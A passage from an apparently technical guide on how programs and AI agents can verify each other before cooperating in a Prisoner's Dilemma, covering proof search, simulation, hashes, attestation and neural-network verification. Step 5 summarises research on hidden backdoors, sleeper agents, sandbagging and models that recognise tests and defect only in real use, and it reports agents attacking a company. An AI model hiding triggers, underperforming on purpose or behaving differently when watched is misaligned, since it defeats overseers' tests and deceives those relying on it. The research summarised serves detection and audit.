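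The table gives 3 for DUPOC against CUPOD, but for years this was only a conjecture. Critch and colleagues expected DUPOC to defect and CUPOD to cooperate, and listed the case as an open problem. The two programs look like mirror images. This suggests that they should play opposite actions but doesn't prove it, because exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the checker represented C by a shorter symbol than D, a proof about C could fit within k when the matching proof about D did not.

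Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by building a formal system in which the two actions really are interchangeable:

1. The system is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action. An added axiom states that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without settling which is which.
2. Take any proof and exchange the two symbols throughout. The arithmetic axioms don't contain them, and the system includes the added axiom in both orders. The result is therefore a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with exactly the same length.
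3. Now exchange C and D everywhere in two programs, including in the statements that they search for. By the previous step, each new search succeeds exactly when the old one did. The exchanged programs therefore play the exchanged actions.
4. Exchanging C and D turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC. So whatever DUPOC plays against CUPOD, CUPOD plays the opposite against DUPOC.
5. Either DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects, or the reverse. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects on it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

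This holds at every budget, large or small, as long as both programs have the same one. It holds for the system that Duclaux and colleagues built, and the argument doesn't carry over as it stands to a system that treats the two actions differently. A therefore has to know which proof system the programs use. (Duclaux and colleagues had Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verify this result and the others reported here. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.)

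Specialists can misjudge even very short programs of this kind. DIMCID, another program from Critch and colleagues, searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other defects" and defects if it finds one. They posed DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program once its budget is large. If DIMCID defects, the statement it tries to prove is true whatever the opponent's code, because the first half is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

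### When a failed search decides the outcome

CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC because it fails to find a proof that DUPOC defects. DUPOC does defect, so this is a true statement with no proof of length k or less. Such gaps can leave the outcome of a game unknown even to someone who has both programs in full. Duclaux and colleagues give this example:

```
def CupodTrollBot(k, other):
    if proof_search(k, "other is the program CUPOD(k)"):  return D
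    return C
```

Suppose CupodTrollBot meets DUPOC with the same budget. DUPOC isn't CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot cannot find a proof that it is, and cooperates. A human reader can see this at once, but DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, and nobody knows whether it can.

DUPOC would have to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, meaning that no string of up to k symbols is a valid proof of a certain false statement. Proving that the statement is false is easy. But an inconsistent system can prove false statements too, so DUPOC also needs to prove that no proof of up to about k symbols in its own formal system leads to a contradiction.

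For any fixed k this is provable, because there are only finitely many strings to rule out. Logicians have shown that the length of the shortest such proof must be at least k raised to some small positive power, but they don't know whether it can be as short as about k. If DUPOC did find its proof, that would settle the question, because adding a few lines to it would prove the system's consistency up to about k in about k symbols.

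If the proof fits, both programs cooperate and each gets 2. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets −1. A designer who submits CupodTrollBot against DUPOC can't tell which will happen, even though neither program contains any randomness, hidden settings or outside services.

The formal system cannot always prove within k symbols that a search for a proof of at most k symbols has failed. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. The program cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. No such proof can exist, because finding it would make the program cooperate and the proved statement would be false. The search therefore fails and the program defects. If the system could always prove within k symbols that such a search had failed, it could also prove within k symbols that this program defects,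 and the search would have found that proof.

CupodTrollBot's designer can easily fix this by replacing the proof search with a direct comparison of texts. The program then behaves exactly as before, but DUPOC can verify the comparison with a short proof.

PrudentBot, from the work of Barasz and colleagues, is harder to repair. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot. It therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3, where DUPOC gets 2. But when it meets DUPOC or its own copy, the second proof requires showing that a search fails. Two PrudentBots cooperate if such proofs fit within the budget and defect if they don't. The original PrudentBot, which had no budget, used a stronger set of axioms for its second proof. Duclaux and colleagues note that with budgets, only the budget can be strengthened.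 A larger budget would help one program reason about another with a smaller budget, but two PrudentBots can't each have the larger one.

### Equilibria among eight programs

Even where every outcome is known, reading each other's source doesn't force the designers to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria of the designers' game when both must choose from the same eight programs, with the payoffs used here. The list contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that run the other program to see how it treats someone else:

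| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Does whatever the other program does to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program does to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the other program cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its treatment |

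The designers may also choose among the programs at random. The equilibria fall into three groups:

| Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each | Examples, with the same choice by both designers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | DUPOC always; or CooperateBot 2/3, DUPOC 1/3 |
| 11/18 | 1.5 | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 |
| 0 | 0 | DefectBot always; or DefectBot 2/3, OBot 1/3 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each designer submits DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. DUPOC is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria, and it makes defection unprofitable. Against the mix of CooperateBot and DUPOC in the table, a designer who switches to DefectBot gets a payoff of 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is 2, the same as for mutual cooperation. If DUPOC's share of the mix were any smaller, switching would raise the designer's average payoff.

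The results above assume that DUPOC doesn't find the proofs it needs against DBot and EBot. Whether it does depends on the open question about failed searches. If it does, the three groups remain and two more appear, with mutual cooperation at probabilities 14/27 and 43/147.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium either way. A's designer can read every program on the list and still get 0 if B's designer expected defection and submitted DefectBot. Firms that want the better equilibrium have to coordinate on it some other way, such as by announcing in advance that they will run DUPOC.

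### Running the other program instead

A program could skip the proofs and just run its counterpart to see what it does. But if A runs B, and B's first step is to run A, neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way out in 2019, which Cooper and colleagues describe and extend. The program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what its counterpart does in a simulation:

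```
def grounded(other):
    if random() < 0.05:  return C
    return run(other, against=grounded)
```

When two copies of the program, A and B, meet, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on, until one copy draws a number below 0.05 and cooperates. Each copy above it then takes the same action, so A and B always cooperate. The chain has a 5 percent chance of stopping at each level, so it runs through 20 copies on average and more than 90 in about 1 percent of trades.

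Now suppose B's designer submits a program that cooperates with this one with probability p. A then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, and B's firm averages

$$3(0.05 + 0.95p) - p = 0.15 + 1.85p.$$

That is highest at p = 1, where it equals 2, so B's firm can't gain by defecting. DefectBot averages 0.15 against this program, and A averages −0.05. Lowering the chance of stopping to 1 percent reduces A's average loss to 0.01 but lengthens the average chain to 100 copies.

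Simulation also works for programs that nobody can analyze. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but anyone who has the network can run it. Simulation also treats two programs the same way if they behave the same, so stray comments don't matter.

To simulate B, A needs everything that affects B's action, including B's code, any model it uses, and the settings, stored state and outside replies from Steps 1 and 2. If B really has 12 recorded losses and A simulates it with 4, A learns what B would have done with 4. Each simulated copy must also draw its own random number, because if they all reuse a single draw, the chain of simulations never ends in 95 percent of trades.

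B must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from the real trade, and attestation makes this harder to ensure. An attested program can request a signed statement about itself from the hardware. A copy of B that A runs on an ordinary machine can't get one, so B's designer could write B to cooperate when the request fails and defect when it succeeds. A can inspect B's code for such a test, or run the copy on trusted hardware of the same kind. A must still check that B's action doesn't depend on other signs of where it is running, such as its network address.

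Oesterheld's program doesn't extend well to three or more players. If each copy has a 5 percent chance of stopping and otherwise simulates both other players, it starts 1.9 new copies on average. After ten levels, there are more than 600 copies on average, and the number keeps growing. Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids the growth but loses information. If player 1 sees player 2 defect, it can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3 for cheating.

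Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all players a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below the threshold. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates every player, including itself, with some of the leading numbers removed. Every simulated copy has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process ends. Each program gets a history of simulated moves instead of a single one.

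Such programs can use the shared sequence to sustain any payoffs the players could achieve together, as long as each player gets more than the worst the others could force on it. Without the sequence, simulation cannot sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's comparison of texts can. For A and B, a shared sequence would be another outside input to trace, because an operator who chose its numbers could control how deep the simulation goes.

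### Two programs that name each other's hash

Many designers would rather have their program check a hash than search for proofs or run simulations. A's designer studies B's code once, decides it is safe, and writes into A's program "cooperate if the other side's hash is this one". This becomes difficult when B's designer wants to do the same with A's hash.

Write H for the hash function, and let a(h) and b(h) be the two program texts with the other side's hash h filled in. The designers need two hashes that satisfy

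$$h_A = H(a(h_B)) \quad\text{and}\quad h_B = H(b(h_A)).$$

With a 256-bit hash, each guess for A's hash has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of working, and nobody knows a better method than guessing, so finding one that works would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. Adding filler to the programs allows more guesses but doesn't make any of them more likely to succeed.

**Comparing with one's own hash.** If both firms run the same program, each copy can compare the other side's hash with its own. This is CliqueBot again, so the firms must run identical builds and update them together. Suppose the shared program gets an update every four weeks, and each firm installs it at a random moment during the following week. The firms then run different versions for an average of 2.3 days out of every 28, so about 8 percent of attempted trades fail and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.83. If the firms need different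 behavior, such as different price limits, the program must read those values from outside the measured text, and A has to trace them as in Step 2.

Two different programs can use a similar trick if the firms write them together. Each text contains the source of both programs, with a label that marks which one to run. A's program can use quining to reconstruct B's complete text and then hash it, so it never needs to store B's hash. Any change to either program changes both hashes, so each firm needs the other's agreement for every bug fix.

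Both programs can contain a third party's public key and cooperate with any program whose hash that party has signed. This avoids the circle because the key exists before either program does, and the party signs the hashes after both programs are finished. The signer only has to certify that each program cooperates with every program the signer has signed, and it can check each one separately.

A now depends on the signer's judgment, as it did on the evaluator in Step 3. If A's designer wrongly approves a hostile program, only A gets −1, but if the signer does, the hostile program can take 3 from everyone who uses that key. This can continue until the signer revokes the signature and the revocation reaches every program. An operator can delay the revocation, because it is another input.

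Once both programs are written and their hashes exist, each program can load its list of approved hashes from a file at runtime. But B's operator can then remove A's hash from B's list after A has checked B's hash, so the list works like the hidden bit in Step 1.

The designers can fix this by having the measured code record the list, as in Step 2, and sign the reading. A then cooperates only if B's hash is on A's list and A's hash is on B's signed list. B applies the same rule. Neither program has to predict the other's decision, because both lists are fixed before the programs compare them. B also needs Step 2's protection against restarts.

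Each firm's list must contain the hash of the other firm's program without that program's list. Some platforms let a program add files to its measurement later, and a designer might want to include the list there for safety. But if each list had to contain the other firm's combined hash, each would have to exist before the other, which is the same circularity as before.

### Who attests first

Suppose A sends its attestation first, and B's operator waits to see it before deciding which program to load. B's operator then has a free choice among replies. If A's program can recognize and respond to whichever one it picks, the best replies are:

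| A's program | B's best reply | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | −1 | 3 |
| CUPOD | DUPOC | −1 | 3 |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | CliqueBot | 2 | 2 |
| DUPOC | DUPOC | 2 | 2 |

Going first doesn't hurt A if it runs CliqueBot or DUPOC, because neither cooperates with a program that defects on it. It does hurt A if A was relying on B not knowing its program. Two CUPODs would both defect and get 0 each, but if B sees first that A runs CUPOD, it can switch to DUPOC and get 3.

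Going first can even be an advantage. Suppose that before A has chosen a program, B commits to cooperating half the time with any program that always cooperates with B, and to defecting on all others. If A accepts by always cooperating, A averages 0.5 and B averages 2.5, the same split as in the first section. If A refuses, both get 0, so a designer who cares only about this trade will accept.

A is safe from such an offer if it has already committed to DUPOC. B can't prove that its program always cooperates, so DUPOC defects and B gets 0. If B knows this in advance, it does better to offer full cooperation and get 2. Each firm therefore has a reason to commit early and to prove that it did. The nonce in an attestation can't prove this, because it shows only that the hardware signed after the other side's request. To show that it committed first, A would have to publish its attestation in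 a public log with reliable dates, and B would have to believe that A can't load another program afterwards. If both firms rush to commit to the half-time rule, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and get 0.

The firms can remove the effect of order by committing before they reveal. After exchanging nonces, each side sends a hash of its attestation combined with a long random string. Once both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its attestation and the string. Neither side can then pick its program in response to the other's. One side can still refuse to reveal, so the measured code should cancel if an attestation is missing.

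Order matters again when the programs announce that they are ready. Suppose B signs first, A signs second, and each sends its file only after it has both statements. A already has B's statement when it signs, so A sends its file. But B's operator controls B's network connection and can block A's statement. B's program then cancels, and B's firm has A's file without having sent its own. Another round of confirmations only moves the risk to whoever sends the last one. This is the two generals problem in computer science. When messages can be lost, no fixed number of them can make both sides certain that they agree. The deposit from Step 2 covers this case because B's firm gets its money back only with a receipt for the real file.

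## Step 5: judge a neural policy whose weights are known

In many agents, a language model makes the final choice between cooperating and defecting. One version of B in Step 2 worked this way, with the model running at another company. Suppose B's firm now runs the model inside the measured program and publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt and the settings. A then has B's complete policy and can run it on any input. But A can't read the policy as it could read B's code, so it has to rely on partial proofs, inspection and tests.

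### Why weights are harder to read than code

A network with fixed weights does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If B's designer also caps the number of tokens, every run halts and A could in principle try every input, so Rice's theorem is not the obstacle. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of 20 tokens each, which is too many to try.

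With code, A can skip most inputs because the conditions in the text show which values matter, but weights don't show this. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Its network has one input x and two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. A reader can see that in a few seconds in a network with two units, but not in one with 70 billion weights.

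Many different sets of weights also compute the same function. Doubling the weight into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it changes the hash but not the output. Reordering the units in a layer has the same effect, and a network with six layers of 50 units has more than 10³⁸⁶ such orderings. A hash mismatch between two networks is therefore even weaker evidence of different behavior than a mismatch between two programs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give this redundancy as one reason an agent can't usefully take another agent's weights as input. They avoid the problem by having a language model write each agent's policy as source code, which would take A back to Step 3.

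A also lacks a precise statement to prove. "Cooperates with every trustworthy partner" would have to be restated as a condition on the network's numerical inputs, and nobody has a formal definition of a trustworthy message.

### How a verifier works

Where A can state a property in numbers, a program called a neural network verifier may be able to prove it. Suppose B's policy reads one number x between 0 and 1, computes

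$$y = \max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,x-0.5),$$

and defects if y is above 0.8. A verifier could prove as follows that B never defects:

1. It bounds each unit separately. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. That doesn't rule out a value above 0.8.
2. It splits the problem at the point where the second unit switches on. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit is 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5.
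3. If x is above 0.5, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

In both cases y stays below 0.8. One unit needed a split here, but splitting 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers are usable because good bounds settle most cases without splitting.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that produces a given kind of output is NP-complete, so the problem is hard in the worst case. A network can encode logical formulas like the one in Step 3 because a ReLU unit can compute the "or" of three values that are each 0 or 1, as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

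They nevertheless proved useful facts about 45 networks of 300 units each, built for a prototype system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. One was that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also tried to prove that small changes to the input never alter the advice anywhere in the input space. This requires comparing two copies of the network, and it succeeded only for small networks.

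### What verifiers could prove in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition measures progress since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The table shows how many problems the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled by finding a proof or a counterexample.

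| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Safety rules over ranges of 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Holds for every state within set limits, with 2 to 6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for a whole region around a sentence's rephrasings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
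| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class if each color value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class if selected pixels change | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft networks are the ones from 2017. Some proofs about them originally took days or never finished, but three tools now settle every problem within a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

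The largest network has 138 million parameters, about 1/500 of the 70 billion in the model from Step 1. Those proofs also cover only small regions around particular images. A comparable proof about B would show only that its decision stays the same when the numbers in one particular message change slightly. Proofs about every allowed input exist only for networks with a few input numbers.

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. Those in the competition have about one-millionth as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter model, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. The developers of α,β-CROWN supplied these problems after removing most of those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal a tool that reports proofs of false properties. ACT was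 also penalized for ten answers on other problems.

The sentence classifier comes closest to B's task. It violated 662 of the 1,080 properties, even though its designers had trained it to resist counterexamples. The proofs also start from 30 numbers that a separate language model computed from each sentence, and nobody verified that model.

A must also be able to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Most verifiers use exact arithmetic in their analysis, but the network runs with rounding, so a result near the boundary can differ between the proof and the real run. The organizers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check. A could then ask B's firm for such a proof, as with the proof-carrying code in Step 3.

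If the trade is narrow enough, A can test every possible input instead of using a verifier. If B's measured code passes the model only 20 bits of outside information, there are about a million possible inputs. At 1,000 runs per second, A can try them all in under 18 minutes, however large the model is. This works only if the same input always gives the same answer, which is not true of most deployed models.

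### Triggers that no efficient inspection can find

B's firm might have trained the model to defect only on a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied how well a dishonest trainer can hide such a backdoor. In their setting, anyone with the trainer's secret key can slightly change almost any input so that the network gives a different answer.

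They proved two main results, for inspectors with different access:

- **The inspector can only query the network.** The trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient inspector finds even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **The inspector has all the weights and the training data.** For some simple kinds of network, no efficient test distinguishes one with a backdoor from an honest one. For networks trained with a method called random Fourier features, this assumes that a certain problem from lattice cryptography is hard. For networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and random weights, it assumes that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard.

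The second result rules out an efficient inspection method that works for all networks, but it doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way.

The theorem also limits what verifiers can do for those simple kinds of network. A sound verifier never certifies a network with a backdoor as safe from small changes to its input. If an efficient one also approved honest networks of the same kind, A could use it to tell the two apart, which contradicts the theorem. So an efficient, sound verifier must reject nearly all the honest networks too. An honest designer can respond as in Step 3, by choosing a network that a verifier can approve.

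The trigger also has to fit in the input. A long document that B's operator can alter has plenty of room for one, but if the model sees only 20 bits and A has tried every combination, no untested input is left.

### What auditors have detected

Inspectors may find many hidden behaviors without contradicting the theorem, especially if the designer did not use cryptography to hide them. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 60 test problems, some of which have counterexamples that standard search methods rarely find. The winning tool found 45 counterexamples and another found 7. The networks were small, with about 1.7 million parameters.

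Researchers have had some success judging language models by their activations, the intermediate values a network computes during a run. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. In a follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained a simple classifier on the activations of such models. Given one run that was about to trigger the bad behavior and one that wasn't, the classifier scored the first higher more than 99 percent of the time.

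A classifier of this kind raises an alarm when the trigger arrives, so nobody has to find the trigger in advance. B's designer could add it to the checks in the redesigned B of Step 2, so that an alarm cancels the trade. But the researchers planted these behaviors themselves and didn't try to hide them from the classifier. B's firm could train its model until a published classifier no longer raised the alarm.

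An auditor's access also affects what an audit can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A's access would be somewhere in between, since a firm that publishes its weights often keeps its training data private.

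Detection was less reliable when a second team was working against the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team trained models to deliberately do worse than they could on tests, and the auditing team couldn't reliably distinguish these models from honest ones. A should therefore treat an alarm as a good reason to refuse, but treat the absence of one as much weaker evidence.

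### Why the same weights and prompt give different answers

Language models usually choose each token at random. The network gives every possible token a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose the model must answer C or D and scores C higher by 3. At T = 1 it answers D about 4.7 percent of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 0.25 percent. At T = 0 the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the answer should be the same every time.

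In practice, a model with known weights often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 tokens of text about the physicist Richard Feynman. They made the request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City.

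The cause is rounding error that can vary with how many people are using the server. On a computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), so the order of addition matters. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and for speed it may group the additions differently depending on the batch's size. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

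When Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication on the same data, the results matched to the last bit every time. This counts against many engineers' view that identical inputs give different outputs because graphics chips finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), a software developer who summarized the work, quotes its explanation that servers using other kinds of processor have the same problem.

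The fix is to write the calculations so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch. With that change, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 shorter requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. A faster version took 42 seconds, about 60 percent longer than the ordinary software.

This could matter in the trade even if B's model is rarely close to a tie between C and D. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a small difference early on can lead to a different conclusion. B's operator also controls what else is in the batch and could vary it until the model answers D, as with the repeated restarts in Step 2. Fixing the order of addition removes this option, and the measured program should include the software that fixes it. To reproduce B's answer exactly, A would generally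 also need the same type of chip and the same software versions.

If the designer wants random sampling as well, the measured program should fix the random seed in a way the operator can't influence. Otherwise the operator can keep resampling until it gets a D.

### What 300 clean trials show

When A can't prove anything about the model, it can test it. Suppose B's model defects with probability q on inputs of a certain kind. It then passes n independent trials without defecting with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 300, this falls to 5 percent at

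$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994.$$

A model that defects more than 1 percent of the time would therefore pass all 300 trials less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this value of q a 95 percent upper bound. A quick approximation is 3/n:

| Trials without a defection | 95 percent upper bound on q | A's average payoff at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.71 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.97 |
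| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.00 |

If A sends its file, the payoffs are 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q. One defection in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

The trials have to be independent. If A writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, the model may treat all ten versions alike. The evidence is then closer to 30 trials than to 300, and the bound is nearer 9.5 percent.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the way A drew its tests. Suppose 5 percent of real trades involve something the tests never included, such as a message in another language, and the model defects on all of those. If its defection rate on the rest is within the 1 percent bound, it defects in up to 0.95 × 1% + 5% ≈ 6 percent of all trades, and A's average can fall to about 1.82. If B's operator chooses the input, it can pick one that makes the model defect every time, and A gets −1.

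Knowing the weights lets A run as many tests as its computing power allows, without B's firm finding out. A can also use the weights to calculate which small changes to an input push the model toward D, and test them. This search is much better than random testing at finding ordinary weaknesses, but not at finding the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

### A model that can recognize a test

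The calculation changes if the model behaves differently during tests. Suppose it cooperates whenever it classifies an input as a test and defects whenever it classifies one as a real trade. Let m be the probability that it mistakes a test for a real trade. It then passes 300 trials with probability (1 − m)³⁰⁰, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 1 percent on m. It gives no bound on how often the model defects in real trades, which could be 100 percent.

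More tests help only if some of them are convincing. If m is 0.1 percent, A needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a defection, and if m is 0, no number of trials is enough.

Current models can recognize many tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether conversations came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a group of human judges. This result doesn't show that models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

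A can make it harder for the model to tell tests from real trades by controlling what it sees. B's measured code could turn every trade, real or test, into the same short form and withhold dates, network addresses and attestations. A could then test the model on forms from past trades. The model might still recognize an old trade number or an unusual price, so A should check that the real and test forms have similar values.

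### Attested test results

If B's firm is willing to have its model tested but not to publish the weights, trusted hardware can certify the test, much as it certified the audit of secret source code in Step 3. A public test program loads B's weights, prompt and settings, runs the test set and counts the defections. The hardware signs the result together with the hashes of the test program and everything it loaded. Before the trade, A checks that B's current attestation contains the same hashes for the model, prompt and settings.

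In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues built a system of this kind and tried it with Meta's Llama 3.1 on standard benchmarks. Jin and colleagues say it lets users know that the model they are talking to has passed an audit. They also mention Chantasantitam and colleagues' *PAL\*M* (2026), which attests to properties of large generative models, including how well they perform on tests. In principle, cryptographic proofs could do the same without trusted hardware, but Jin and colleagues think they require too much computation to be practical.

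An auditor can also keep its questions secret, since they stay inside the protected machine. This prevents B's firm from training the model on the exact test, as it easily could if the test were public. The questions still have to resemble real trades, and A has to trust the auditor to ensure that they do.

Every change to the model or prompt requires a new audit. Jin and colleagues say an advantage of their guardrail system is that it doesn't need one. A small test of 300 trials takes 14 minutes at 2.8 seconds per reply, the average in one of their experiments.

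The signature makes the result hard to fake but doesn't make it stronger evidence. An attested score of 0 defections in 300 trials gives the same 1 percent bound as before, with the same exceptions for unfamiliar inputs and recognizable tests. As with the repeated audits in Step 3, A also needs to know how many attempts the firm made. If the firm tests 60 models that each defect 1 percent of the time, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one passes all 300 trials.

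### When both agents run the same model

Many firms use the same few language models, so A and B may well have identical weights. Unlike two copies of CliqueBot, they may still make different choices, because a language model's prompt can affect its behavior as much as its weights do. If one prompt contains "protect our files" and the other "build partnerships", the two agents may act quite differently, as the Kimi K2 agents in Step 3 did when their instructions differed.

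Even a statement about the opponent can change a model's choice. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund that benefits everyone. Telling a model that it was playing itself, rather than "another AI agent", significantly changed how much it cooperated. The setting was simple and involved only four models, but the result suggests that A shouldn't assume a model is more likely to cooperate when told it is playing itself.

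A real incident gives mixed evidence about whether agents cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to reports cited by Duclaux and colleagues, the agents cooperated even when this seemed individually irrational, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. But METR, a research organization that investigated the incident, reported in August 2026 that only about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. These numbers can't be used as cooperation rates for the trade because the agents weren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with known payoffs.

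Different prompts can leave one agent worse off. Suppose the shared model cooperates 95 percent of the time when given A's prompt and 60 percent when given B's, and the two agents make their random draws independently. A then averages 3 × 0.60 − 0.95 = 0.85, and B averages 3 × 0.95 − 0.60 = 2.25.

One argument for cooperating with a copy treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the copy's. Let r be the probability that the copy makes the same choice. Cooperating then yields 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1 on average, and defecting yields 3(1 − r). Cooperation is better if r is above 2/3. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. The argument also works only if the choices are connected. If both copies draw at random and A already knows how often the model cooperates when given B's prompt, A's draw gives it no further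 information about B's.

The designers' incentives are a more serious problem. Duclaux and colleagues model agents with only partial information about each other, such as knowing that they share a base model. Each program receives a probability for each program the other side might be running. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, better information allowed more cooperation. But if A can verify only the weights, B's operator can change the prompt to "always defect" without A noticing. The prompt then works like the hidden bit in Step 1, and both sides defect in equilibrium.

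The hash must therefore cover the prompt and settings as well as the weights. Even then the inputs can differ, since each agent normally sees its own file as "mine" and the other's as "theirs". The measured code can remove that difference by giving both copies the same neutral description of the trade, with the two files in alphabetical order. It can also derive one random seed from values that both sides committed to before revealing them, and use calculations whose results don't depend on the batch.

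On the same hardware and software, both copies then run exactly the same computation and get the same answer. If the model cooperates 90 percent of the time, each firm averages 1.8, the same as with independent draws. But A never gets junk in return for its file, because either both firms get 2 or both get 0.

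## Step 6: decide whether to cooperate, and design an agent that others can predict

After the first five steps, A may have a good forecast of what B will do, but that alone doesn't settle whether A should send its file. If B will send the real file no matter what, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A has a reason to cooperate only if B would treat a defecting A worse, so A needs one forecast of what B will do if A cooperates and another of what B will do if A defects.

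### The gap between two probabilities

Let p be the probability that B cooperates if A's program cooperates with B, and let q be the probability that B cooperates if A's program defects. The two can differ because B receives A's hash or source code before it acts.

A program that cooperates earns A an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. A program that defects earns 3q. Cooperating is therefore better when

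$$3p - 1 > 3q, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p - q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The 1/3 is what A loses by sending a file (1) divided by what it gains by receiving one (3). If A sends, it loses 1 for certain, and its chance of gaining 3 rises by p − q.

| Counterpart | p | q | A's average if it cooperates | A's average if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot, when A's cooperating program is a copy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
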